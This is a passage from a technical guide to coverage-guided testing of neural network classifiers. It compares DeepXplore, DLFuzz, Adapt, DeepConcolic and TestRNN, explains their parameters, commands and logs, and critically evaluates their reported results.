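| λ₁ | higher values put more weight on changing network j's answer, lower ones on keeping the others' | 1 |
| λ₂ | higher values put more weight on activating new neurons | 0.1 |
| Step size s | large steps can overshoot, small ones need more iterations | 10 |
| Activation threshold t | higher values make neurons harder to cover | 0 |
| Number of seeds | how many inputs the search starts from | 2,000 |
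| Gradient steps per seed | how long to work on one seed before giving up | no limit in the published algorithm |

Without a limit on gradient steps, the run would never get past a seed on which the networks always agree. Pei and colleagues stopped after 1,000 steps in an experiment with nearly identical networks.

The best step size depends on the data. For ImageNet, the average time to the first disagreement fell from 9.3 seconds with s = 0.01 to 1.06 seconds with s = 10, then rose to 6.66 seconds with s = 100. For MNIST, the smallest step was the fastest. Pei and colleagues describe λ₂ = 0.5 as close to optimal for all five datasets, but it was the lowest of the four values they compared. Every increase slowed the search on every dataset, as one would expect if the coverage term competes with the search for disagreements.

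### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on fifteen networks, with 2,000 random seeds for each:

| Task | Networks | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Steering a car | three versions of DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | three networks | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
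| Malicious Android apps | three networks | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

Finding a disagreement took less than a second on average on a laptop with a graphics card. In 2017 this was strong evidence that accurate networks could be made to fail with little computation, but the counts don't show that coverage helped find the failures.

A smaller experiment on MNIST did test the coverage term, by switching it off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1) with a threshold of 0.25:

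| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements, off → on | "Diversity", off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The coverage term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the resulting inputs were more diverse, and they rightly point out that many failures can share one cause. But they measure diversity as the average total pixel change between each new image and its seed. Since this experiment allowed only lighting changes, a higher value means that the images became brighter or darker by a larger amount, not that they exposed different kinds of error.

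Starting from nine seeds, DeepXplore covered every neuron outside the fully connected layers of each digit network in under eight seconds. Pei and colleagues excluded the fully connected layers because some of their neurons are very hard to activate.

### DLFuzz: one network compared with itself

DLFuzz needs only one network. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, compare the network's answer before and after a mutation, and count a change of label as a failure. The objective is

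Σ cᵢ − c + λ × Σ nᵢ

Here c is the network's confidence in its original label, the cᵢ are its confidences in the next k most likely labels, and the nᵢ are the values of m chosen neurons. By default, k is 4 and m is 10. DLFuzz calculates the gradient once per seed and by default applies it three times. A mutant that adds enough coverage and stays close to the original becomes a new seed. The required increase in coverage shrinks during the run because new coverage gets harder to find.

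The tester can choose neurons that earlier tests activated often, neurons they activated rarely, neurons with the largest weights, or neurons close to the activation threshold, and can combine these rules. All four performed about equally well, though choosing often-activated neurons worked slightly better.

turned2670's *DLFuzz* repository documents the command more fully than DeepXplore's README does:

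```
cd ImageNet
python gen_diff.py [2] 0.25 10 0602 3 vgg16
```

| Argument | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `[2]` | list of neuron-selection rules |
| `0.25` | activation threshold |
| `10` | number of neurons to target |
| `0602` | output folder for the failures |
| `3` | mutations per seed |
| `vgg16` | network to test |

The README doesn't explain whether `[2]` is the second rule in the paper or, counting from zero, the third. None of the six arguments sets λ, k or the distance limit, so changing them requires editing the code.

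Guo, Jiang and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on six image classifiers, using 20 random images for each. DLFuzz found 2.4 to 6.8 times as many failures, with changes to the images that were 80% to 97% smaller, and its average coverage was 1.1% to 5.6% higher. It took 20% less time per failure on average, but 59% more on ResNet50, where selecting among 94,056 neurons is slow.

The failure counts favour DLFuzz because DeepXplore leaves a seed after one disagreement. One pass through 20 images can therefore yield at most 20 DeepXplore failures, whereas DLFuzz can save several variants of the same image. DLFuzz's smaller changes are a real advantage, since it has no second network for comparison if a mutation changes what the image shows. The DLFuzz team inspected all 366 failures and found no image changed in this way, but Riccio and Tonella's volunteers later found many among the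 house-number images DLFuzz generated.

### Adapt: learning which neurons to target

In *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) noticed that no fixed rule for choosing neurons worked well everywhere. Their tool, Adapt, learns a rule during the run.

Adapt describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features. Seventeen of these never change, such as the neuron's layer type or whether its weights are among the largest 10%. The other twelve depend on the run so far, such as whether any test has activated the neuron. A selection strategy is a list of 29 numbers between −1 and 1, one per feature. A neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has, and Adapt targets the ten neurons with the highest scores.

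The learning works like selective breeding:

1. Create 100 random strategies, run the search with each, and record which targets it covers.
2. From the latest 300 records, pick the smallest group of strategies (at most 50) that together cover the most targets.
3. Fill any remaining places with the strategies that covered the most individually, even if step 2 already picked them.
4. Make 100 new strategies. Each takes every number at random from one of two selected parents, plus a little noise.
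5. Run the search with the new strategies and return to step 2.

Suppose there are three places and six strategies, which cover the targets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {2, 4}, {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Step 2 picks the strategies that cover {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, which together cover all six targets. Step 3 fills the third place with the {1, 2, 3, 4} strategy again, which makes it twice as likely to become a parent.

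Lee and colleagues spent ten minutes on each of 20 images for two LeNet networks, and an hour on each of ten images for VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They kept the average L2 distance from the original (the square root of the summed squared changes) within 0.05. The results for VGG-19 with neuron coverage are below, where a "distinct wrong label" is a new combination of original image and wrong answer.

| How the tool picks neurons | Failures per image | Distinct wrong labels | Images with a failure |
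|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | 5,301 | 265 | 10 of 10 |
| three of DLFuzz's rules in turn | 2,131 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| at random | 1,135 | 56 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepXplore's rule (never activated) | 695 | 25 | 5 of 10 |
| DLFuzz's best rule (often activated) | 4,713 | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| TensorFuzz (noise, no gradients) | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Raw failure counts can be misleading. DLFuzz's best rule kept targeting the same neurons and produced thousands of nearly identical inputs with only nine distinct wrong labels. Adapt reached 67.8% neuron coverage, against 49.5% for the runner-up. Its lead was much smaller on ResNet-50, where it found 15 distinct wrong labels and the runner-up found 11.

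TensorFuzz found no failures on any of the four networks, although it tried more mutants than Adapt. When only small changes are allowed, following a gradient is far more effective at finding failures than adding noise.

The comparison with DeepXplore and DLFuzz is less informative. Lee and colleagues ran DeepXplore on a single labelled network, which removes its central idea. The search algorithm they describe for all the gradient tools also only increases the chosen neurons' values, without the terms that push towards a wrong label. If they ran it as described, they compared rules for picking neurons rather than the original tools. With neuron coverage, DeepXplore's rule found fewer distinct wrong labels than random choice on three networks and the same number on the fourth, possibly in part because inactive ReLU neurons have zero gradient.

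Adapt learned to select different kinds of neurons on different networks. With neuron coverage, it learned to favour neurons in the last quarter of the layers on three networks but to avoid them on VGG-19, which ends in fully connected layers. On both LeNets, it avoided the most frequently activated neurons, which DLFuzz targets by default.

### Gradient attacks, and when these tools don't apply

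With λ₂ = 0, which removes the coverage term, DeepXplore is close to an ordinary gradient attack on one network, except that it also tries to keep the other networks' predictions unchanged. DeepXplore and DLFuzz therefore differ from an attack mainly in the coverage term, and DLFuzz also reuses inputs that add coverage. Adapt's search has no term for wrong labels, so the failures it finds are a by-product of activating neurons.

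Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore's inputs covered 33.2% more neurons than the same number of adversarial examples, but DeepXplore optimizes for coverage and adversarial attacks don't. None of the three experiments compares how many failures the tool and an ordinary attack find in the same time, so they don't show that a tester who only wants to find wrong answers should prefer the coverage tools.

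All three tools need access to the network's weights and a calculation that is differentiable from input to output. They therefore can't test a model that is available only through an online service, or one that rounds its numbers to integers, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Text is also harder to handle because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

DeepXplore also needs at least two networks for the same task. Pei and colleagues estimate that training another could take up to seven days for VGG-16 on one graphics card of the time. The networks can't be too alike. When the training sets of two LeNet-1 networks differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It took 257 steps on average when the training sets differed by 10,000 images, and 70 when one network had an extra filter per layer.

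Developers often compress a network and want to know how the nearly identical result differs from the original. *DiffChaser* (2019) searches for inputs on which the two disagree, without using gradients. Later work generates whole images instead of adjusting pixels. *DiG IN* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make images that one classifier labels with high confidence and another does not. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) generates inputs on which models of similar accuracy disagree, to help developers choose between the models or combine them. These disagreements are useful for that purpose even before anyone knows which model is wrong.

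## Generating inputs with a constraint solver: a DeepConcolic run step by step

A constraint solver calculates the whole change to an input at once, while a gradient shows only which way to change it, not how far to go or whether the change will reach the target. Given a target neuron and a test that almost activates it, the solver either returns a nearby input that activates the neuron or reports that its equations have no solution. DeepConcolic applies this method, called concolic testing, to neural networks. The name combines "concrete", for real runs of the system, and "symbolic", for equations about runs that haven't happened.

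### From program paths to activation patterns

A concolic tool for ordinary software runs the program on one input and records which branches the program takes. It then picks a path the program has not taken, collects the conditions an input must meet to follow that path, and uses a solver to find such an input. For the four-byte secret code from the first section, the tool would read the condition in each check and solve it instead of guessing.

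In a ReLU network, the activation pattern is the counterpart of a program path. It lists which hidden neurons are active for a given input. A network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, too many for a tool to try them all unless the network is very small. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* notes that even deciding whether any set of tests can meet a given coverage requirement is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

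The problem is much easier when the pattern is fixed. This settles whether each ReLU passes its value on unchanged or outputs 0, so the network reduces to a chain of weighted sums. Finding the closest input that satisfies linear conditions is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle efficiently. DeepConcolic therefore takes the pattern from an existing test and searches only the inputs that share it.

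### The algorithm on a small example

The 2018 algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run all current tests and find the pair of uncovered target and existing test that is closest to success. For neuron coverage, this is the pair with the highest value before ReLU, multiplied by a factor that makes layers with large and small values comparable.
2. Ask the solver for a new input that meets the target.
3. Check that the new input is close enough to one with a known label.
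4. If it is, add it to the tests and cross off the targets it covers. If not, try again until a cost limit runs out, then record the target as failed.

In Sun and colleagues' toy network, the seed (0.1, 0.05) gives the first three neurons pre-ReLU values of 0.45, −0.1 and −0.05, and the next three 0.9, 1.35 and −0.45. Ignoring the layer factor, the inactive neuron closest to activation is the one that computes x₂ − x₁, at −0.05. The smallest change that activates it lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by slightly more than 0.025 each, so the new test is about (0.074, 0.076).

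The target was in the first hidden layer, so the solver had no earlier neurons to hold fixed. When the target is the last neuron of the next layer, the solver must also keep the first layer's activation pattern the same as on the seed, where only the first neuron is active. Under that pattern, the new target's value is −(4x₁ + x₂). The pattern also requires 4x₁ + x₂ to be at least 0, so the target can never be positive and the solver reports failure.

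The same target is easy to reach from the new test because the neuron that computes x₂ − x₁ is now active too, and it feeds the target with a weight of 9. The target's value becomes 8x₂ − 13x₁, and moving each input value by another 0.017 makes it positive. The resulting input, (0.057, 0.093), is only 0.043 from the original seed in L-infinity distance.

As the example shows, the solver is guaranteed to find a suitable input only if one exists among inputs that share the chosen test's pattern, although Sun and colleagues describe it as guaranteed to find one whenever one exists. "Infeasible" in a DeepConcolic log therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is unreachable, even within the distance limit. More seeds give the solver more patterns to work from.

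### The linear programme

Let t be the chosen test, x the new input, and u and v a neuron's value before and after ReLU. The programme for neuron coverage is

```
minimise  d
such that
  -d <= x_j - t_j <= d          for every input value j
  u = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 ... for every neuron up to the target
  u >= 0  and  v = u            for earlier neurons active on t
  u <  0  and  v = 0            for earlier neurons inactive on t
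  u >  0                        for the target
```

"Earlier" means in a layer before the target's. Neurons in the target's layer and later layers are free to change because they can't affect the target. The first line of conditions prevents any input value from changing by more than d, which makes d the L-infinity distance. L2 distance would not work here because it involves squares, which are not linear.

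Other criteria need only small changes. For neuron boundary coverage, the last line requires u to be above the highest value seen in training or below the lowest. For sign-sign coverage, the programme switches both neurons of a pair and holds the others in the first neuron's layer fixed. The algorithm picks a first neuron whose value is close to 0, because it is the easiest to switch.

The solver doesn't always return the smallest possible change, because DeepConcolic sets a random minimum for d, between 1 and about 26 grey levels. The distances that Berthier and colleagues print for solver runs on clothing images are all within this range, from 4 to 23 grey levels, so they may reflect the random minimum more than the difficulty of the target.

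### Searching pixel by pixel, or along a gradient

The number of changed pixels is not a linear function either, so DeepConcolic uses a different search for L0 distance. It comes from *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018), where the aim was to change a network's label by altering as few pixels as possible. Adapted to a target neuron, the search works like this:

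1. Take each pixel by itself, try a grid of values for it, and record the value that helps most.
2. Rank the pixels by how much they help.
3. Apply the best change, then the best two together, then the best three, until the neuron is active.
4. Undo any change that turns out to be unnecessary.

The first step needs 7,840 runs of the network (784 pixels with ten values each), but a graphics processor can do them in large batches. In the toy example, this search would raise x₂ from 0.05 to just above 0.1 and leave x₁ unchanged. That changes one value instead of two, but by twice as much as the solver's solution.

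The ranking treats pixels separately, so it can miss two pixels that help only together. Ruan and colleagues' full method also tries pairs and larger groups, and they prove that its estimates eventually converge on the true minimum. But a 784-pixel image has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples, so the computation needed for that guarantee grows quickly.

The gradient engine is for sign-sign coverage in networks too large for the solver. In Sun and colleagues' version, it starts from an ordinary image and a copy altered by the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount. If neurons that should stay fixed have switched, the engine moves the copy back towards the original; otherwise, it moves the copy further away. It adjusts the step size by binary search and gives up after a set number of steps.

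The gradient engine scans all the starting images, whereas the solver and the pixel search each work from one chosen test. Berthier and colleagues expect it to find more adversarial examples because it follows the same gradients as an adversarial attack.

### The command and its options

The command `python3 -m deepconcolic.gen_fashion_mnist` trains two clothing classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and saves them in `/tmp`. After copying them to `saved_models`, the tester can start a run for neuron coverage and L0 distance:

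```
python3 -m deepconcolic.main \
  --model saved_models/fashion_mnist_medium.h5 \
  --dataset fashion_mnist --outputs outs/fm-medium/nc-l0 \
  --criterion nc --norm l0 \
  --layers activation activation_1 activation_2 \
  --max-iterations 100 --save-all-tests
```

| Option | What it sets |
|---|---|
| `--criterion` | what to cover: `nc` for neuron coverage, `ssclp` or `ssc` for sign-sign coverage, `bfc` or `bfdc` for the feature criteria |
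| `--norm` | the distance: `linf` or `l0` |
| `--layers` | the layers whose neurons count as targets |
| `--init` | the number of correctly classified images to start from, 1 by default |
| `--max-iterations` | the maximum number of attempts, successful or not |
| `--save-all-tests` | keep every generated test, not just the adversarial ones |
| `--rng-seed` | the starting point for random choices, so that a run can be repeated |

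The option `--fuzzing` switches to an experimental engine that mutates inputs at random. Otherwise, DeepConcolic selects the search engine based on the criterion and the norm. `l0` selects the pixel search and `linf` the solver, except that `ssc` uses gradients. The similar names `ssc` and `ssclp` ("lp" for linear programming) can easily lead users to pick the wrong engine for sign-sign coverage.

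*DeepConcolic* (2019), a short paper describing the tool for a software engineering conference, presents testing chosen parts of a network as a new feature. Choosing which parts to test is also the main way to limit computation, since the constraint problems are larger for deep layers.

Berthier and colleagues' example commands don't set `--rng-seed`, so anyone who repeats them will probably start from a different image and get somewhat different numbers. Results can vary even with the option set, because the solver may have its own source of randomness.

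### Reading the neuron coverage logs

The command above takes less than a minute on a desktop computer. The three layers have 26,916 neurons in total, so each percentage in the log corresponds to a whole number of neurons.

| Line in the log | What it means |
|---|---|
| `#0 NC: 36.49130629%` | The seed activates 9,822 neurons before the search begins. |
| `Targeting activation of (1, 4, 27) in conv2d` | The next target is the neuron at row 1, column 4 of filter 27, counting from 0. |
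| `#1 NC: 36.95942934% with new test case at L0 distance 1: passed` | Changing one pixel activated the target, and the network kept its label. The total is now 9,948 neurons. |
| `#63 NC: 50.53499777% with new test case at L0 distance 1: adversarial` | Changing one pixel changed the label. |
| `#64 NC: 50.53499777% after failed attempt` | The search found no acceptable input, so coverage stayed the same. |
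| `#100 NC: 56.94010997% with new test case at L0 distance 1: passed` | The last attempt succeeded, and the total is 15,326 neurons. |

The log names `conv2d` although the command asked for `activation`. Both names refer to the same neurons, before and after ReLU.

The first new test had a single target but activated 126 new neurons. Each pixel away from the image's edge feeds nine positions in each of 32 filters, or 288 neurons in the first layer, and these feed many neurons in later layers. A large change to one pixel can therefore cover many targets at once. Over the run, 92 tests activated 5,504 new neurons, about 60 per test, and the other eight attempts failed. Four of the 92 tests were adversarial examples, according to the last line of the log.

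"Passed" means only that the new input kept the expected label. The 2018 DeepConcolic paper takes that label from the nearest input with a known label, but the 2021 tutorial describes comparing the new input with the test it came from, which may itself be generated. In that case, small changes could add up over several generations without showing in the logged distance. Before reporting a failure, the tester should compare the failing input with the original image.

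For the solver, Berthier and colleagues use `--norm linf`, name only the first layer, and stop after ten iterations. The run still takes up to 15 minutes with the free solver:

| Iteration | Neuron coverage | Active neurons, of 21,632 | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.49% | 8,110 | – |
| 1 | 37.51% | 8,114 | 4 grey levels |
| 2 | 37.55% | 8,123 | 12 grey levels |
| 10 | 37.84% | 8,185 | 23 grey levels |

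All ten attempts produced a test, and none of the tests was adversarial. They added 75 neurons, or 7.5 per test.

The final percentages, 56.94% for the L0 pixel search and 37.84% for the solver, aren't directly comparable. The L0 run counts neurons in three layers and the solver run in one, they start from different random images, and one has ten times as many iterations. A fair comparison would use the same layer, seed image and amount of time. The pixel search would probably still cover more neurons, because each attempt takes under a second, while a solver attempt can take up to a minute and a half. The pixel search can also turn a pixel from black to white, which affects nearby neurons far more than a slight change of shade.

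### Two versions of sign-sign coverage

Sign-sign coverage, whose targets are pairs of neurons, is much harder to raise. Berthier and colleagues ran the solver on it with these options:

```
--criterion ssclp --norm linf --layers activation_1 \
--init 100 --max-iterations 10
```

Coverage starts at 0% even though the run begins with 100 images, because DeepConcolic does not check whether any two of them already cover a pair. Coverage rises to 0.00086% with the first new test and 0.0034% after ten iterations. Seven of the ten attempts fail. A typical problem has more than 100,000 constraints, and the run takes less than 15 minutes with CPLEX.

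Berthier and colleagues say they left out the deepest ReLU layer, `activation_2`, to save time, but in the log the first target is a neuron in `dense`, the layer that feeds it. It is worth checking the log to see which layers a run actually targets, especially when the layer list is meant to limit the running time.

The gradient engine reaches much higher coverage than the solver, but under a looser rule. With `--criterion ssc` and `--mcdc-cond-ratio 0.1`, ten iterations take about 12 minutes and raise coverage from 0% to 1.37%, about 400 times the solver's score. The second option lets up to a tenth of the neurons in the earlier layer switch together, instead of exactly one. For a target in `dense`, the earlier layer has 5,184 neurons, so about 518 could change at once. Such a test no longer shows that one particular neuron affects another, which was the reason for adapting MC/DC.

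The seven new tests from this run are very close to ordinary images, and none is adversarial. In every log line that Berthier and colleagues print, the largest pixel change is two grey levels.

### Feature coverage, and why it can stay flat

The feature criteria need a file that `deepconcolic.dbnabstr` creates and the tester passes to the main program with `--bn-abstr`. The solver can target a feature as easily as a neuron because principal component analysis defines each feature as a weighted sum of activations, so "feature 0 is below −66.3" is just another linear constraint.

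Berthier and colleagues started from 100 images and ran ten iterations with each norm. Both runs began at 86.67%, or 39 of 45 intervals. The L0 run then went as follows:

| Iterations | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | new test, 5 pixels changed | 88.89% |
| 2 | new test, 5 pixels changed | 91.11% |
| 3–5 | failed | 91.11% |
| 6 | new test, 14 pixels changed | 93.33% |
| 7 | new test, 5 pixels changed, adversarial | 95.56% |
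| 8–10 | failed | 95.56% |

Each success covered one more interval. All the targets in this log are open-ended intervals at the extremes of the first layer's three features, such as everything below −66.3 or everything above 106. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021), which introduced the criterion, adds two such intervals to each feature for values beyond the training range, so a request for three intervals per feature produced five. The paper assumes that these open-ended intervals correspond to unusual cases, but they are not always rare, since the 100 images seem to have reached all of them in the two deeper layers.

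With the solver and L-infinity distance, coverage stayed at 86.67%, although five of the ten attempts produced a test that DeepConcolic accepted. Berthier and colleagues give two reasons. First, coverage counts only whether a test is inside an interval, so moving a feature from −40 to −60 does not raise coverage if the interval begins at −66.3. Second, the equations are approximate. Three features leave out most of the variation in a layer, and the encoding also simplifies the network, so an input that solves the equations can miss its target when the real network runs on it.

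DeepConcolic keeps these tests because they tend to be closer to the target than the images they came from, and a later attempt can start from them. In the log lines that Berthier and colleagues show from this run, all the attempts target the interval below −66.3, starting from different tests. The pixel search reached the same interval on its first attempt by changing five pixels. If the score stays flat while many tests are accepted, the search may be slowly approaching a distant target, or the allowed changes may be too small to reach it.

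For the stricter feature-dependence criterion, the solver produced only two tests in ten iterations, which took up to an hour with CPLEX. Coverage still rose from 81.40% to 86.67%. Most of the increase came in a single step, because one new combination of features can complete several targets.

Across all these runs on clothing images, the solver produced 20 tests, none of them adversarial, and the pixel search produced 96, five of them adversarial. These samples are too small to show that the solver is worse at finding failures. If the solver's tests were adversarial at the pixel search's rate of about one in 19, a set of 20 would contain no adversarial examples about a third of the time.

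### What the 2018 experiments found

The 2018 paper ran DeepConcolic for far longer, up to 12 hours per run on a 24-core machine, and averaged coverage over at least ten runs. It compared the tool with DeepXplore on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, starting from a single random image. DeepXplore also needed two more networks to compare outputs with.

| Neuron coverage | DeepConcolic, L-infinity | DeepConcolic, L0 | DeepXplore, three image constraints |
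|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 95.91% | 80.77% to 82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 98.63% | 77.56% to 83.25% |

DeepConcolic covered more neurons than DeepXplore in every case, by 1.7 to 21 percentage points. But DeepXplore finished within seconds, and the paper doesn't report what it would have covered with more seeds and as much time as DeepConcolic. The comparison does show that a solver can activate neurons that a quick gradient search leaves inactive, which matters to anyone who has to meet a particular coverage goal.

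The paper also reports what share of the generated tests were adversarial. It counted only those within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, or 76 grey levels, or within 100 changed pixels:

| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

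The choice of distance strongly affects the share of adversarial examples, and in opposite directions for the two networks. With neuron coverage, the share on MNIST was 26 times as high with L-infinity as with L0, while on CIFAR-10 it was seven times as high with L0 as with L-infinity. A tester who tries only one norm could easily misjudge a network. Some of the adversarial examples differ from the original by one pixel or one grey level, the smallest change possible. The limit of 76 grey levels is generous, however, and the paper describes some of its MNIST failures as gradually swapping black and white.

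The sign-sign and boundary runs had easier conditions than the neuron coverage runs because they began with 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons. The pixel search was too slow for sign-sign coverage, so the table has gaps.

Sun and colleagues got very different results for sign-sign coverage with the same kind of solver. On ten small MNIST networks, they covered 86.7% to 100% of the pairs, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial, compared with 0.02% in the table. The networks differ, and Sun and colleagues appear to have counted adversarial examples at any distance, which would explain part of the gap. They also found that testing only the ten strongest connections into each neuron gave similar results with far fewer targets.

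None of these experiments compares the solver with random changes to the same images, so the adversarial shares don't show whether aiming at neurons helps to find failures. The 2018 paper includes a random baseline for another property, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the network's output to the change in input that caused it. A high value suggests that small changes can have large effects. For one MNIST image, a million random pairs of nearby inputs reached a ratio of at most 3.23, while DeepConcolic's search reached 10.38. That search adjusts inputs step by step to increase the ratio, without using the linear programme, so this result is little evidence about the solver.

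### Which networks the solver can handle

The programme grows with every layer between the input and the target, because each earlier neuron adds variables and constraints. Sun and colleagues measured this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 55 to 98 neurons:

| Layers of the target pair | Variables | Constraints | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 862 | 3,290 | 0.49 |
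| 4 and 5 | 991 | 3,548 | 0.75 |
| 6 and 7 | 1,164 | 3,894 | 0.94 |

Sun and colleagues call these problems lightweight, and they are for this network, which has only 378 hidden neurons. Most of the variables are the 784 pixels. The problems grow linearly with depth, but they stay lightweight only if the layers are small. The clothing classifier has 21,632 neurons in its first ReLU layer alone, and every problem for a later layer has to include them.

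For VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, Sun and colleagues switched to the gradient search and treated each group of neurons as a unit. Their targets were 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of groups, a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, and the share was higher for larger groups.

DeepConcolic tests only feed-forward classifiers, though Berthier and colleagues suggest it could handle networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, if the tester defined how large an error counts as a failure. Neuron and sign-sign coverage need ReLU because a curved activation function would make the equations nonlinear whatever the activation pattern. The feature criteria can also measure layers without ReLU, such as pooling layers, and are DeepConcolic's only option for them.

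Guo and colleagues consider it a deeper problem than speed that it is unclear what a network's equations should represent. A path through a program corresponds to a sequence of decisions that a programmer wrote, but a network has no such explicit structure. They consider the on-or-off state of neurons a shallow description of a network's behaviour and suggest looking for targets that reflect what the network has learned. DeepConcolic's feature criteria are a step towards such targets.

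## Setting the iteration limit and deciding when to stop

A run ends when it reaches a coverage goal, runs out of inputs to try, or hits the limit the tester set. In practice, it usually hits the limit first. The limit is hard to choose well because the tools count different things.

### What one iteration means

| Tool and setting | One step | What a limit of 100 allows |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, `--max-iterations` | one attempt at one target, successful or not | up to 100 new tests |
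| DeepConcolic with `--fuzzing`, `--num-tests` | one random mutant per process | 100 mutants for each process |
| DeepHunter, `-max_iteration` | picking one seed and mutating it | 100 batches of mutants |
| MindSpore Armour, `max_iters` | one seed with a batch of mutants, 20 by default | up to 2,000 mutants |
| TestRNN, `--TestCaseNum` | one test case | 100 tests |
| DeepXplore, gradient steps per seed | one change to one input | at most one saved input per visit to a seed |

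Equal limits therefore don't mean equal effort, and even runs that produce the same number of tests can need very different amounts of computation. For example, one DeepConcolic attempt with the pixel search can run the network thousands of times. Xie and colleagues don't say how many mutants DeepHunter makes per iteration, so converting its limit into a number of tests requires reading the code.

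Defaults also vary within a single tool. In MindSpore's source code, `Fuzzer` stops after 10,000 seeds by default, but its variant `SensitivityMaximizingFuzzer` stops after 1,000. DeepConcolic's fuzzing engine also defaults to 1,000 iterations. Berthier and colleagues report that an example with `--num-tests 10` takes about three hours, and that the time grows in proportion to this number. At that rate, the default would take more than 12 days.

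### How five runs on activity data ended

Berthier and colleagues' runs on the smartphone activity data show why the reason a run stopped matters more than the number of iterations. None of these five runs found an adversarial example:

| Criterion and distance | Seeds | Attempts, of the limit | Coverage | New tests | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, L0 | 1 | 3 of 100 | 99.38% → 100% | 3 | full coverage |
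| Neuron coverage, L-infinity | 1 | 100 of 100 | 99.38% → 99.38% | 0 | limit |
| Feature coverage, L0 | 1 | 30 of 1,000 | 33.33% → 33.33% | 0 | no candidates left |
| Feature coverage, L0 | 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 40.00% → 88.89% | 111 | limit |
| Feature coverage, L-infinity | 100 | 100 of 100 | 40.00% → 40.00% | 74 | limit |

The first run reached full coverage and stopped after adding three tests, because its seed had left only three neurons uncovered. The criterion was far too easy to meet, which is a reason to change it.

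The second run reached its limit of 100 attempts, and all of them failed. It had one input and three uncovered neurons, so the solver had only three input-target pairs to try. Each new attempt at a pair changed only the random minimum distance, so raising the limit to 10,000 would probably not have helped. Adding more seed inputs would have been a better use of the time.

The third run stopped early with the message "Unable to find a new candidate input!" The network has 15 hidden features with three intervals each, which makes 45 targets. Each input covers exactly one interval per feature, so the run's only seed left 30 targets uncovered. The run seems to have tried each of these once from that seed before stopping.

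Starting from 100 seeds instead of one greatly increased coverage. The fourth run covered 40 of the 45 intervals, although 889 of its 1,000 attempts failed. Its last three attempts all targeted the same interval from different inputs. By then the run had 211 inputs and five uncovered intervals, which make 1,055 possible input-interval pairs, so it probably had pairs left to try when it reached the limit. A higher limit might have helped, but the tester should first check how long the score had been at 88.89%.

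The rise from 40% to 88.89% came entirely from pushing features outside their training range. For this network, the middle interval of each feature spans the values seen in training, and the two outer intervals contain everything beyond them. One ordinary input was enough to cover all 15 middle intervals. A stopping rule based on this score would therefore reward a search for pushing features further outside that range.

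In the fifth run, as on the clothing images, the solver kept producing acceptable tests (74 in all) without reaching a new interval.

Berthier and colleagues also plot a larger set of generated records, of which the network classified 1,714 correctly and 54 wrongly, so it does have failures to find.

### TestRNN: coverage and failures level off at different times

TestRNN is a 2019 tool for recurrent networks, which read an input as a sequence and carry a memory from each step to the next. It tests LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a widely used type. In Berthier and colleagues' example, an LSTM reads a clothing image one row of pixels at a time, and TestRNN measures steps 4 to 24. It reports several criteria at once, including three of its own:

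- Step-wise coverage has one target per step, which a test covers if the network's short-term memory changes by more than a threshold.
- Boundary coverage also has one target per step. A test covers it if the network keeps an unusually large share of its long-term memory at that step.
- Temporal coverage follows the short-term memory across all 21 steps. It divides this curve into five segments and labels each one with one of three symbols, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns.

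Berthier and colleagues' run took less than ten minutes. This command repeats it, with the options in a different order:

```
python3 -m testRNN.main --model fashion_mnist \
  --outputs testrnn-fm --seq [4,24] \
  --symbols_TC 3 --threshold_BC 0.7 --threshold_SC 0.6 \
  --Mutation random --TestCaseNum 10000
```

The tool logs its results after every 1,000 tests:

| Tests | Neuron coverage | Step-wise | Boundary | Temporal | Adversarial examples |
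|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 14% | 10% | 79% | 149 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 24% | 33% | 89% | 366 |
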